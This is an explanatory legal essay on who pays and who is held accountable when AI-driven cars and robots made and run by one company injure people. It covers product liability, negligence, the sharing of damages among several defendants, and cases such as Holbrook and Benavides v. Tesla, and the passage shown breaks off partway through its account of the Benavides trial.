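# Accountability for physical harm caused by vertically integrated AI firms

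## What it means for one company to control the model, the robot and its use

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a car, a robot arm, a delivery robot or a humanoid. Unlike a chatbot, such a machine can knock a person down. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) traces accidental injuries to badly specified goals, broken hardware, and models trained in simulations that did not match the real world. It also lists unclear liability as a risk, because after an injury people may not know whom to blame or how to collect damages.

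Industrial robots usually involve several companies. One makes the arm, another builds it into a production line, and a third runs the factory. Some newer firms do nearly all of this themselves. Tesla trains the model that drives its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and also builds the car and runs the taxi service. An integrated firm is one company, or several under common ownership, that controls the AI model, the physical machine and its operation. When its machine hurts somebody, it may be easier or harder to hold anyone accountable than when several separate companies contributed to the accident.

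### The layers, and what each controller decides

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes embodied AI as a stack of computing power, models, robot hardware, integration and deployment. When analysing accidents, it helps to divide the stack by the decisions that can injure someone. If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist at a junction at night, the fault could lie in any of five layers.

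| Layer | What its controller decides | How the cyclist could get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training data, how the system recognises objects and picks its movements, when it is good enough to release | The model misclassifies the bicycle as a road sign |
| Machine | Sensors, brakes, motors, body, top speed and force | The brakes respond late |
| Installation | How the sensors and computers go into the car, or the robot into its workplace, and which tests come first | A technician mounts a camera a few degrees off |
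| Operation | Where, when and in what weather the machine works, and who helps it from a distance | Staff send the car out in fog it cannot handle |
| Maintenance and updates | When to clean, repair or withdraw a machine, and what new software it receives | A depot misses a dirty lens, or last week's update makes the car pass closer to bicycles |

Real accidents rarely have a single cause. A dirty lens does damage only if the model handles blurred images badly and the car cannot detect the blur, so the maintenance depot and the model's developer can each sincerely blame the other. A traditional carmaker lost most of its control over a car once it was sold, but a company that can update a machine's software keeps that control for years and can introduce or remove a fault long after the sale.

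### From separate suppliers to a single firm

Hardly any company sits exactly at either end of the range. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, illustrates the separate end. It sells a robot model that runs on many makers' machines, for about $300 per robot per month according to Sacra's *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids*, a note for investors. A factory that subscribed would get its model from one firm and its robot from another. The factory might hire an integrator to build the robot into a working installation, which it would then operate itself.

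Tesla's Cybercab service in Austin, Texas, which opened on 3 September 2026, is near the other end. Riders order through Tesla's own app, which sends a Cybercab or a Model Y depending on availability and the number of passengers. Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026) explains that a rider who wants to get out presses a stop button, and the car then pulls over when it can do so safely and connects the rider to Tesla's support staff. The service is still small. On the evening before the launch, Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles on the Texas register, 45 of them Cybercabs. Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. Every carmaker in the United States certifies its own vehicles, but Tesla also operates the taxi service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, opened an inquiry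 into the certification on launch day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

Even this arrangement is already loosening. In October, every new Cybercab still went into Tesla's own fleet, but the company planned to deliver a small batch to customers by the end of the year (Potter, *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*). In November, it invited selected customers to buy one for $29,990, plus $3,600 a year for the autonomous features (Cabral, 2026, *Tesla invites select customers to order their own driverless Cybercab*). A private owner would take over part of the operator's role by deciding where and when the car goes. But the car will not move without the subscription (TechSpot, 2026, *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers*), and Tesla keeps control of the model, its updates and, in effect, whether the car can be used.

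Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is only partly integrated. It writes the driving system and runs the service, but it buys the cars. Workers fit the system to electric Jaguars at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, that Waymo set up with the manufacturer Magna. Waymo then has to validate each car before it carries riders, and cars for the Phoenix fleet can pick up a passenger less than 30 minutes after leaving the factory (Waymo, *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing*, 2025). Waymo also uses vans from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, which opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 under the name Ojai (Washenko, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, 2026). In Phoenix, another company, Moove, agreed to take on fleet operations, facilities and charging, while Waymo stayed responsible for validating and operating the driving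 system (Waymo, *Next stop Miami*, 2024). A crash there could therefore result from a faulty Jaguar brake, a mistake at the Magna plant or a Moove depot, or an error by Waymo's own model.

A newer deal with Toyota makes Waymo slightly less integrated. Under the agreement, which Waymo (2026) announced in October, Toyota will build electric bZ4X cars and fit them with Waymo's hardware at its Takaoka plant in Japan, with testing in Japan due to start in 2027. Toyota will then control the car and much of the installation. The two companies are also exploring the technology for privately owned cars, which would add the owner as another party.

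Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, looks more like Tesla. It designed its robot's actuators (the motorised joints), batteries, sensors, structures and electronics in-house, and developed the AI model, Helix. It also assembles the robots in its own factory, whose first line can make up to 12,000 a year. Part of the reason Figure designed almost the whole machine from scratch is that humanoid robots had no established supply chain, as The Robot Report noted. It still uses outside vendors for individual parts.

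Figure's robots, however, can work in other companies' factories. In June 2026 BMW announced that the latest model, Figure 03, would work in its plant at Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it had already deployed the previous model, according to The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026). Sacra estimates that Figure charges about $1,000 per robot per month for the full machine as a service. BMW would presumably still decide which tasks the robot gets and who stands near it. BMW also has other suppliers to compare. It planned to pilot AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the technology group Hexagon, in battery assembly and component manufacturing at Leipzig from summer 2026.

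The work behind a delivery robot can be split among several companies, much as it is for Waymo's taxis. Serve Robotics, which grew out of Uber's delivery business, designs its pavement robots and runs the fleet. In 2024 it arranged for Magna to build them, and its early orders came largely through Uber Eats. A pedestrian injured by one of the robots might see only the name on its side and not know that other companies were involved.

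### Paying, explaining, fixing and punishing

"Accountability" covers several separate things, and different bodies deal with them. Civil courts handle compensation for victims, although most claims settle before trial and an insurer often pays.

Investigators work out what happened. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes, publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them. Police and the company also investigate, and the company usually gets the data first.

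Regulators can make a company fix the problem. NHTSA can require car recalls, which now often consist of a software update. For robots, other agencies are responsible. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulates employers, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission covers household goods.

Punishment is mainly the job of prosecutors and criminal courts. Regulators can also impose fines, and in the worst civil cases an American jury can award punitive damages, which are added to compensation and meant to deter.

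One kind of accountability can succeed while others fail. A company can settle with a family on confidential terms, and the public never learns what failed. The NTSB can publish a careful account of a crash that nobody acts on. A recall can repair every car in a fleet without compensating the injured cyclist. Integration may well improve one kind of accountability while weakening another, so a single verdict on whether it is "good for accountability" would hide these differences.

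### Carelessness and defect

An injured person who sues usually argues negligence, strict liability or both. To prove negligence, the cyclist has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused the injury. If engineers saw the car misjudge bicycles in testing and released the software anyway, that would be good evidence of negligence, but the cyclist would first have to obtain the test results.

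Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Product liability law, which makes makers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, often requires proof only that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury.

American lawyers usually sort defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A loose brake line in one car is a manufacturing defect. A braking system too weak for the car's weight is a design defect, since every unit shares it. A manual that omits a known danger gives an inadequate warning.

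A flaw in a trained model fits most naturally under design defects, because every car in the fleet runs a copy of the same software. It is an unusual design flaw, though, because it came out of training and no engineer chose it. Many American courts ask whether the company could feasibly have used a safer design. To answer that for a model, experts have to work out what other data or tests were available and what they would have cost. Strict liability claims over these flaws therefore still involve much of the argument about reasonable care.

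### Who is driving

Accountability for a car crash also depends a good deal on whether a human was supposed to be watching the road. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while a human driver supervises. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped area or a range of weather, and nobody has to watch the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Driver assistance covers levels 1 and 2, and automated driving starts at level 3, where a human must still be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the grade Waymo gives the Toyota cars, the system has to reach a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong.

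Whether Tesla controls the use of a Model Y depends on whether it is running the car as a driverless taxi or a private driver is supervising it. After a crash under driver assistance, the company can argue that the driver should have been paying attention, and a jury may assign the driver part of the blame. Tesla can't make that argument about a Cybercab, because nobody inside could have steered it, but it can still blame a cyclist or another motorist. There may also be questions about the remote assistance staff who respond to a driverless machine's requests for help or send it instructions. At an integrated firm, those staff are normally the firm's own.

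### One defendant, or several witnesses

Integration removes disputes between suppliers, but it also removes independent companies with their own records and their own reasons to speak. Whether accountability improves overall depends on which effect is larger, and the answer may differ by the kind of accountability.

One argument for integration is that it could simplify the injured cyclist's case. With separate suppliers, the model company may blame the sensors, the installer may blame the carmaker, and the depot may blame the last update. American product liability law generally lets injured people sue every seller in the chain, so they will often recover from someone, but each defendant brings lawyers and experts, which makes the case slower and more expensive. A firm that controls every layer can't blame another company for the model, the brakes or the depot. Liu worries mainly that embodied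 AI will spread faster than public institutions can respond, partly because control can gather upstream, with model and platform companies, while the effects, including those on safety, appear downstream where the machines work. Liu writes mostly about jobs and market power, but the point also applies to injuries, and a fully integrated firm controls both the model and how the machines are used. The company that pays for an injury can also change the model, the part or the operating rules, so it has both the motive and the means to prevent the next accident. Its records may also be better connected. Figure's *BotQ*, for example, describes in-house factory software that tracks each part's history and stores the test data for every component.

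However, an integrated firm also controls the evidence about its own product. Disputes between suppliers are expensive, but they produce evidence. A model company that faces a share of the damages has good reason to hand over its own copy of a log showing that the brakes responded late. If a Waymo car crashes, Jaguar, Magna or Moove may hold documents that Waymo cannot withhold. If a Tesla Cybercab crashes, the engineers, fleet managers and support staff may all work for the same company as the lawyers defending the case. Outside companies can also object before anyone gets hurt. A carmaker can refuse to install a system it distrusts, and BMW saw Figure's earlier robot at work before it took the next one.

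Separate suppliers are not always useful witnesses against each other. Their contracts often include confidentiality terms and indemnities, which are promises by one company to cover another's losses, and a supplier whose losses will be covered has little reason to volunteer anything. Evidence about an integrated firm can also come from outside it, including from parts vendors, former employees and, in a taxi, a passenger with a phone. On balance, integration probably makes it easier to get the victim paid and harder to find out what happened. How much harder depends on whether courts, regulators and investigators can get from one company the information that several companies would have had reasons to disclose about each other.

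## The legal claim against the company

Congress has not set a liability standard for driverless cars, so injured people sue under state law, mostly using the ordinary rules on defective products, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings. Jenifer Hanki's suit in San Francisco is one example. Hanki says that she was cycling in a marked lane in February 2025 when a passenger opened the rear door of a driverless Waymo in front of her, and that she hit the door, fell, and collided with a second driverless Waymo that was moving into the lane. Her *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025) accuses Waymo and its parent, Alphabet, of negligence, strict product liability, battery, and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She alleges that Waymo's Safe Exit system failed to warn the passenger properly, according to Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*.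 She has not proved any of these claims in court.

A plaintiff has good reason to plead both negligence and product liability. A negligence claim can succeed even if a self-driving car worked as designed, because it concerns what the company's staff did. *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* (Cowan, 2026), a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, suggests looking for cars sent out in unsafe conditions, poor supervision of remote assistance and earlier incidents that the company ignored. Cowan thinks the complaint should include product claims too, but warns that they are narrower and harder to prove.

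### Judging a design

A manufacturing claim can be judged against the company's own specification. For example, an update that was corrupted when it reached one car would not meet that specification. A warning claim depends on what the company told people, such as how well the car drives in fog. Design claims are harder because the car followed its design, so the jury needs a standard other than the specification.

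Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that a car shouldn't drive into a parked fire engine on a clear afternoon. But few people know how soon a driverless car should recognise a bicycle at night.

Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the danger of the design against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, some states use one test, some the other and some a mixture. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, adopted risk-utility for design defects in its Third Restatement, a summary of the law that many courts follow. Dean Ball observes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that this made design claims more like negligence than strict liability. In California, the injured person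 can win on either test. Under the state's version of risk-utility, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps her a good deal when the design is a trained model, because the company knows which other versions it tried and she doesn't.

A trained model also makes design defects harder to distinguish from manufacturing defects. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, starts from the Third Restatement, under which a product malfunctions when it departs from what its manufacturer intended. An airbag that meets its specification has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger gets hurt. But developers often give an AI system a goal such as "do not crash", which makes every crash a malfunction, however careful the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety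 measures. He would return to an older test based on consumers' expectations, since adequately warned consumers do not expect zero risk. This test works better for a passenger than for a cyclist, who never saw the warning and did not choose the car. Geistfeld's view matters because he leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which members were still discussing in June 2026.

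### Whether the defect caused the injury

The cyclist also has to show that a safer design would have prevented the injury or made it less serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car travelling at 30 miles per hour takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes hard, stopping in about 17 metres in total. The cyclist comes into view 25 metres ahead, but the model misclassifies the bicycle as a road sign until it is 12 metres away, and the car hits it at about 18 miles per hour. A model that recognised the bicycle at 25 metres would have stopped the car with 8 metres to spare, so the flaw caused the collision.

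Now suppose that a parked lorry hid the cyclist until the car was 12 metres away. The model has the same flaw, but a perfect model would also have hit the bicycle at about 18 miles per hour. The design claim therefore fails unless the car should have been going more slowly past the lorry. The experts need the sensor logs to tell these cases apart. They may also need to replay the crash in simulation with a different version of the model, which is nearly impossible without the company's software.

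### Whether a model is a product

Strict liability applies only to products. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property and other things distributed in a similar way, and it excludes services. Software has never fitted this definition neatly. According to barnoldlaw's *Software* (2024), Asaf Lubin's survey of all 50 states found widespread inconsistency. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) reported that most courts that had faced the question had decided software was not a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), for example, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a product claim over a risk-scoring model that New Jersey used to decide whom to release before trial, according to Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025).

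Some courts have since become more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue a strict liability claim over Character.AI, a chatbot app that her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. She later refused to certify the question for an early appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). In a suit against the dating app Grindr, another judge in the same district treated the whole app as a product (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). Judges in the litigation over teenagers and social media have looked at individual features instead. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026)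 points out that a company may have to hand over its internal tests and design records even if it eventually wins the argument.

The claim should be easier to make for embodied AI, because the software runs a machine that is plainly a product. The closest precedent is the Western District of Michigan's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (2021). Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at a factory where robots made trailer hitches. Retractable walls divided the line into zones, and opening a door stopped the robots in that zone only. In July 2015 she climbed over a lowered wall into a zone that was still running, and a robot from the next zone reached in and crushed her head. Her husband argued that the control program should have shut down the whole line whenever anyone opened a door. Judge Hala Jarbou ruled that the program was a product or a component of one, and in any case part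 of the line's design.

The ruling helped Prodomax, which had built the line and wanted the program to count as a product, because Michigan's product liability statute displaces ordinary negligence claims and caps damages unless the jury finds gross negligence. The husband lost his negligence claim and his damages became subject to the cap, but he kept his product claims. Prodomax argued that it could not have foreseen his wife's misuse of the line, but the judge pointed out that the company had put up the walls partly to stop people climbing between zones.

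An integrated taxi firm can also argue that it sells rides rather than a product. Cowan advises lawyers to define the product as the automated driving system, or as its software and sensors, and never as the ride, since a claim about a ride tends to turn into a negligence claim. A firm that builds cars only for its own fleet might also argue that it never put any product on the market, whereas Jaguar sold its cars to Waymo. American courts may well reject this argument, since they have applied strict liability to companies that lease out products, but it gets stronger as a firm keeps more in-house. If it succeeds, the victim has to rely on negligence.

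### The price of a safer design

Within hours of Wanda Holbrook's death, the line was reprogrammed so that opening any door shut down all the zones where she had been working. When a fix is that quick, a company will struggle to argue that it was too expensive. The risk-utility test explicitly weighs the cost of a fix against the harm it would prevent, and the result can depend heavily on the cost of delivering the fix, as an invented example shows.

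Suppose that 10,000 driverless taxis will stay on the road for another five years, and that at night their model recognises some bicycles too late. If the flaw isn't fixed, it will cause six serious injuries, at a cost of $2 million each. Fitting a heat-sensing camera would cost $2,500 per car and prevent five of the injuries. Retraining the model to slow the car when its confidence is low would prevent four, and would cost $2 million for the training and another $2 million in fares lost to slower trips.

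With separate suppliers, the carmaker and the installer each repeat their own safety tests, at a combined cost of $3 million, and the operator spends $700 per car to bring the fleet into its depots. An integrated firm runs one extra set of tests for $1 million and sends the update to every car overnight at negligible cost.

| Fix (all figures invented) | Total cost | Injuries prevented | Value of preventing them |
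|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-sensing camera on every car | $25 million | 5 | $10 million |
| Retrained model, separate suppliers, depot visits | $14 million | 4 | $8 million |
| Retrained model, integrated firm, remote update | $5 million | 4 | $8 million |

A jury that followed the arithmetic would excuse the missing camera and the separate suppliers' use of the old model, but it would find the integrated firm's design defective.

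Most of the difference comes from the remote link. If the separate suppliers could also update the cars remotely, they would save the $7 million in depot visits, and the retrained model would cost $7 million, which would make it just worth having. Integration itself saves only $2 million, plus the time the suppliers would spend arguing over who tests and who pays. If the arguing took six months, the fix would prevent a tenth fewer injuries, and its value would fall to $7.2 million.

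The integrated firm's best reply would be that testing an update is expensive even if sending it is cheap, because a model that gets better at recognising bicycles may get worse at recognising pushchairs. If proper testing cost $5 million instead of $1 million, the total would be $9 million and the firm would win. Real trials are also much less clear-cut, because nobody knows in advance that there will be six injuries, and jurors hear competing estimates from each side's experts.

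### Duties after the car is on the road

Courts normally judge a design by what was feasible when the company sold the product. The company's duties after the sale are lighter. Under the Third Restatement, a seller that learns of a danger may have to warn people, but it generally doesn't have to recall or repair the product unless a government agency orders a recall or the seller carelessly carries out a voluntary one. State law varies. In January 2026 the Michigan Court of Appeals revived a claim by a man who said he crashed when the front forks of his e-bike buckled over a speed bump. The company he sued had already received complaints about damaged forks, and the court left for trial whether it had taken reasonable care to warn riders, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Hoeker v. Arba Int'l, LLC* (2026).

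Those rules suit products that leave the seller's control. An e-bike company may not know who owns its bikes now. Tesla can reach every Cybercab through its software, so it could hardly claim it couldn't find the owners, and a court might reasonably expect it to send a fix along with the warning. It is not yet clear whether courts will make this a legal duty. The question matters less for cars that the firm operates itself. The firm decides every morning to send them out, and a lawyer can argue that each day it ran them on software it knew was faulty was a new act of negligence.

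Companies may worry that an update will look like an admission of fault. Federal courts bar evidence of a later fix as proof that the original was defective, but a plaintiff can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. California's courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases.

### Dividing one award among several companies

The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective. Under the Third Restatement, the maker can also be liable for a sound component if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the final product and the combination was defective. In the Character.AI case, the judge let claims against Google proceed on that theory. Her order referred to allegations that Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape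 Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google said it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not designed the app. A company that only licenses a robot model for other firms' machines would have a better defence than one whose engineers helped tune the model for a particular robot.

Suppliers also drop out of cases. Holbrook's husband brought claims against six defendants. One maker of assembly-line robots won an early dismissal by showing that it was the wrong company to sue. Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019) presents this as a way to avoid the cost of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. The robot maker FANUC left the case by agreement in June 2021. Judge Jarbou then dismissed Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered the line, because the company had neither made nor sold the line, leaving Prodomax as the only defendant.

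When several companies are liable, state law determines how much the injured person can collect from each. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole award from any of them, and that company can then seek contribution from the others for their shares. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. Some states mix the two. In ordinary negligence cases, California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. When one defective product causes the injury, California courts still hold companies in its supply chain jointly liable for all damages.

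To illustrate the difference, suppose a jury awards $10 million, $4 million of it for economic losses. It puts 50% of the blame on the model company, 30% on the carmaker and 20% on the fleet operator. The model company is insolvent and has no insurance.

| Rule (all figures invented) | Cyclist receives | Carmaker pays | Fleet operator pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
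| Joint for economic losses only | $7 million | $4.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Several only | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |

In the first row, the cyclist might collect all $10 million from the carmaker. The carmaker could then claim the operator's own $2 million share, plus $2 million towards the insolvent model company's $5 million share, which the two solvent companies split in proportion to their blame. In states that don't let the carmaker spread the missing share, it ends up paying $8 million. Contracts can change what the companies owe each other. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how AI suppliers use liability limits and indemnities to shift losses to others. These contracts usually don't bind a cyclist who never signed them.

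If one integrated firm made the model and the car and ran the service, it would owe the cyclist the full $10 million under all three rules, with no contribution claims to follow. But the cyclist's recovery would then depend on one company's ability to pay. Suppose that every company has a one-in-ten chance of insolvency, independently of the others, and that any solvent one could pay the whole award. With three jointly liable suppliers, the cyclist gets nothing only if all three fail, a one-in-a-thousand chance, compared with one in ten for the integrated firm. Under several liability, the average recovery is $9 million either way, though a total loss is much less likely with three suppliers. So the integrated firm is clearly better for the victim only where it is more likely to be solvent than the suppliers, or where the cost of suing three companies would use up much of the award. The Future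 of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, has published a model state bill that would authorise joint and several liability along the supply chain of the most advanced AI models.

### The machine as a careless driver

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, think product liability is unsuitable for everyday crashes. When a human driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can prove negligence without expert evidence about the driver's brain. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category of "computer driver", so that an injured person can bring a negligence claim against the manufacturer for the way the car drove. Under the test in Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the manufacturer pays if the computer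 driver took less care than is expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances.

This would make many cases much cheaper. A video of the car running the light might be nearly enough evidence, and the cyclist would not need to identify a better training method. The manufacturer could still argue that the cyclist was partly to blame, as any driver can. States would continue to regulate driving while the federal government regulated equipment. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, keeps product liability for its more usual role. In a separate paper on how safe automated vehicles should be, Koopman and Widen treat avoiding negligent driving as a requirement in addition to a good overall safety record. A human driver with thirty clean years still has to pay for harm caused by running a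 red light, and the same would apply to a fleet that crashes less often than people do.

The proposal also gives people harmed by systems built from separate suppliers' parts one of the advantages of suing an integrated firm. The cyclist can sue the maker of the driving system directly, without first working out whether the camera or the model was at fault. The maker can then pursue its suppliers at its own expense.

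One objection is that an attentive human is the wrong benchmark for a machine that can see in the dark and in every direction at once. If a well-designed car would have avoided the cyclist but no human could have, the cyclist loses under this test and has to rely on product liability. Some legal scholars favour negligence for nearly the opposite reason: they think machines will prevent so many accidents that the law should be more lenient toward the companies supplying them, and negligence is less demanding than strict liability. Making cases simple also has a drawback, because if the video is enough, nobody has to find out in court why the car ran the light. A company could then settle a string of similar claims without anyone outside it learning that they had one cause.

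Lawyers have already tried the idea without a statute. In 2018 the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors over a collision with one of its automated cars in San Francisco, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) discusses the case as the first in which a robot was accused of negligence. The parties settled, so the court never decided whether a car can be negligent. The standard would be harder to apply to other robots. Juries know roughly what a careful driver does, and traffic law covers much of the rest, but there are no comparable rules for a humanoid robot carrying a pan of boiling water through a kitchen.

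### Whom the states call the operator

Many states have decided who counts as the driver under traffic law. A 2017 Texas statute makes the owner of an automated driving system the operator whenever the system is engaged, even if the owner isn't in the car. Tesla is therefore the operator of its Austin taxis when they drive themselves. The statute covers only compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws, so it doesn't settle who pays damages. It can still help a victim, because breaking a traffic law is often strong evidence of negligence.

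The Texas wording will be hard to apply once Tesla sells Cybercabs to private buyers. The statute refers to the owner of the driving system, who may not be the owner of the car, and it defines the system as hardware and software together. A buyer would own the cameras and computers but pay a yearly subscription for the autonomous features. Tesla could argue that the buyer is the operator, and the buyer could argue that Tesla still owns the software that drives the car. If a court agreed with Tesla, people who bought a car without a steering wheel would be responsible for its traffic offences.

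Florida's statute makes the driving system itself the operator, which complicates compensation because software has no money to pay damages. In California, the operator of a car with nobody in the driver's seat is whoever causes the technology to engage. The law firm DK Law, which seeks clients with Waymo claims, interprets that as the company that deploys the cars. Mondaq reports that since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue notices of noncompliance directly to manufacturers or operators.

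### Rulings and settlements so far

The rulings of 2025 and 2026 on driverless cars dealt more with where victims may bring their claims than with whether the cars were defective. Tesla suffered a large loss in the 2025 Benavides case, but that case concerned Autopilot with a human at the wheel. In *Wilkins v. Cruise* (July 2026), the California Court of Appeal sent Gino Wilkins's claims against Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, to private arbitration because he had tapped through a sign-up screen that linked to the terms of service. Wilkins worked for Cruise but was riding as a customer when he was hurt. The arbitration terms began on the twelfth of about 31 phone screens, and the court found that acceptable, according to LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026).

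Wilkins had also sued two General Motors companies that were not parties to the agreement. He alleged that they and Cruise were agents, joint venturers or alter egos of one another, and the court relied partly on that allegation when it let the General Motors companies use the arbitration clause. Lawyers who treat an integrated group as one company to reach the parent's money may therefore also let the parent use the subsidiary's contract terms.

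Waymo's terms contain a similar arbitration clause. Cowan considers it enforceable against account holders and uncertain for their guests, who never clicked to accept the terms. Cyclists and pedestrians without an account can go to court. In ride-hailing cases with a human driver, an injured passenger could arbitrate against the company and still sue the driver in court, an option that passengers in driverless cars don't have.

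A firm that runs driverless cars also loses the defence that it is a technology platform, which ride-hailing companies have tried. In September 2026 an arbitrator held Uber liable for a driver's negligence despite this argument, and awarded $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old woman who was hit and killed by a vehicle after her Uber driver had pulled over beside a southern Californian highway (Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026)).

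There seems to be no public count of how many claims against driverless operators settle. Among injury and other tort cases that closed in the 75 largest US counties in 1992, about three-quarters ended in settlement or voluntary dismissal and about 3% in a trial, according to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. The best-known driverless case began in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her more than 20 feet because it had not detected her underneath. Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, according to a Bloomberg report that Baller Alert cites, so no court had to decide how to divide the blame between Cruise and the driver who hit her first.

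## Sharing the blame with drivers and remote staff

A jury in the Cruise case would have divided the blame by percentages, under a rule called comparative fault. The rule reduces an injured person's award by her own share of the blame. A cyclist with $1 million in losses who is 20% to blame, perhaps because she rode without lights, collects $800,000. In most states she collects nothing if her share is more than about half. The jury can also assign shares to other people, including, in some states, people who are not defendants, such as a driver who has already settled. Where each defendant owes only its own share, the company pays less for every percentage point assigned to someone else.

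An integrated firm has no supplier to blame, so its main defence is usually to blame a human close to the machine. Tesla has sometimes succeeded with this defence in its Autopilot cases. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla settled another case, in which the driver had been playing a game on his phone, just before trial. In both, the dead driver's conduct counted against the claim. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, the victims were bystanders.

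### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steered the car and limited its speed to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62. He was on the phone to American Airlines about a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured.

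Both sides accepted most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 46 metres away, and showed only a visual alert. McGee admitted that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds away at his speed.

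McGee had also collected 23 "strikeouts" in three months of owning the car. A strikeout switches Autopilot off when a driver keeps ignoring prompts to pay attention, but drivers could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee often did that and carried on. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla's records showed all this, but the company had not restricted his use of Autopilot in any significant way.

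### What the jury heard

The plaintiffs sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims, but she sent the design and warning claims to trial and let the jury consider punitive damages. Tesla had argued that McGee alone caused the crash, but Bloom said his admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, as Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters. She allowed the warning claim partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

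The plaintiffs proposed three design changes. A geofence, a software limit on where a feature works, would have kept Autopilot off roads like Card Sound Road. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it anyway. A camera could have checked whether he was watching the road, a better guide to attention than hand pressure on the wheel. Automatic braking could have covered obstacles outside the car's lane. One of the plaintiffs' experts also thought a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

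They also relied heavily on Tesla's marketing. In a commercial released before McGee bought the car, Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one car crashed during filming. In a 2017 TED talk, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years.

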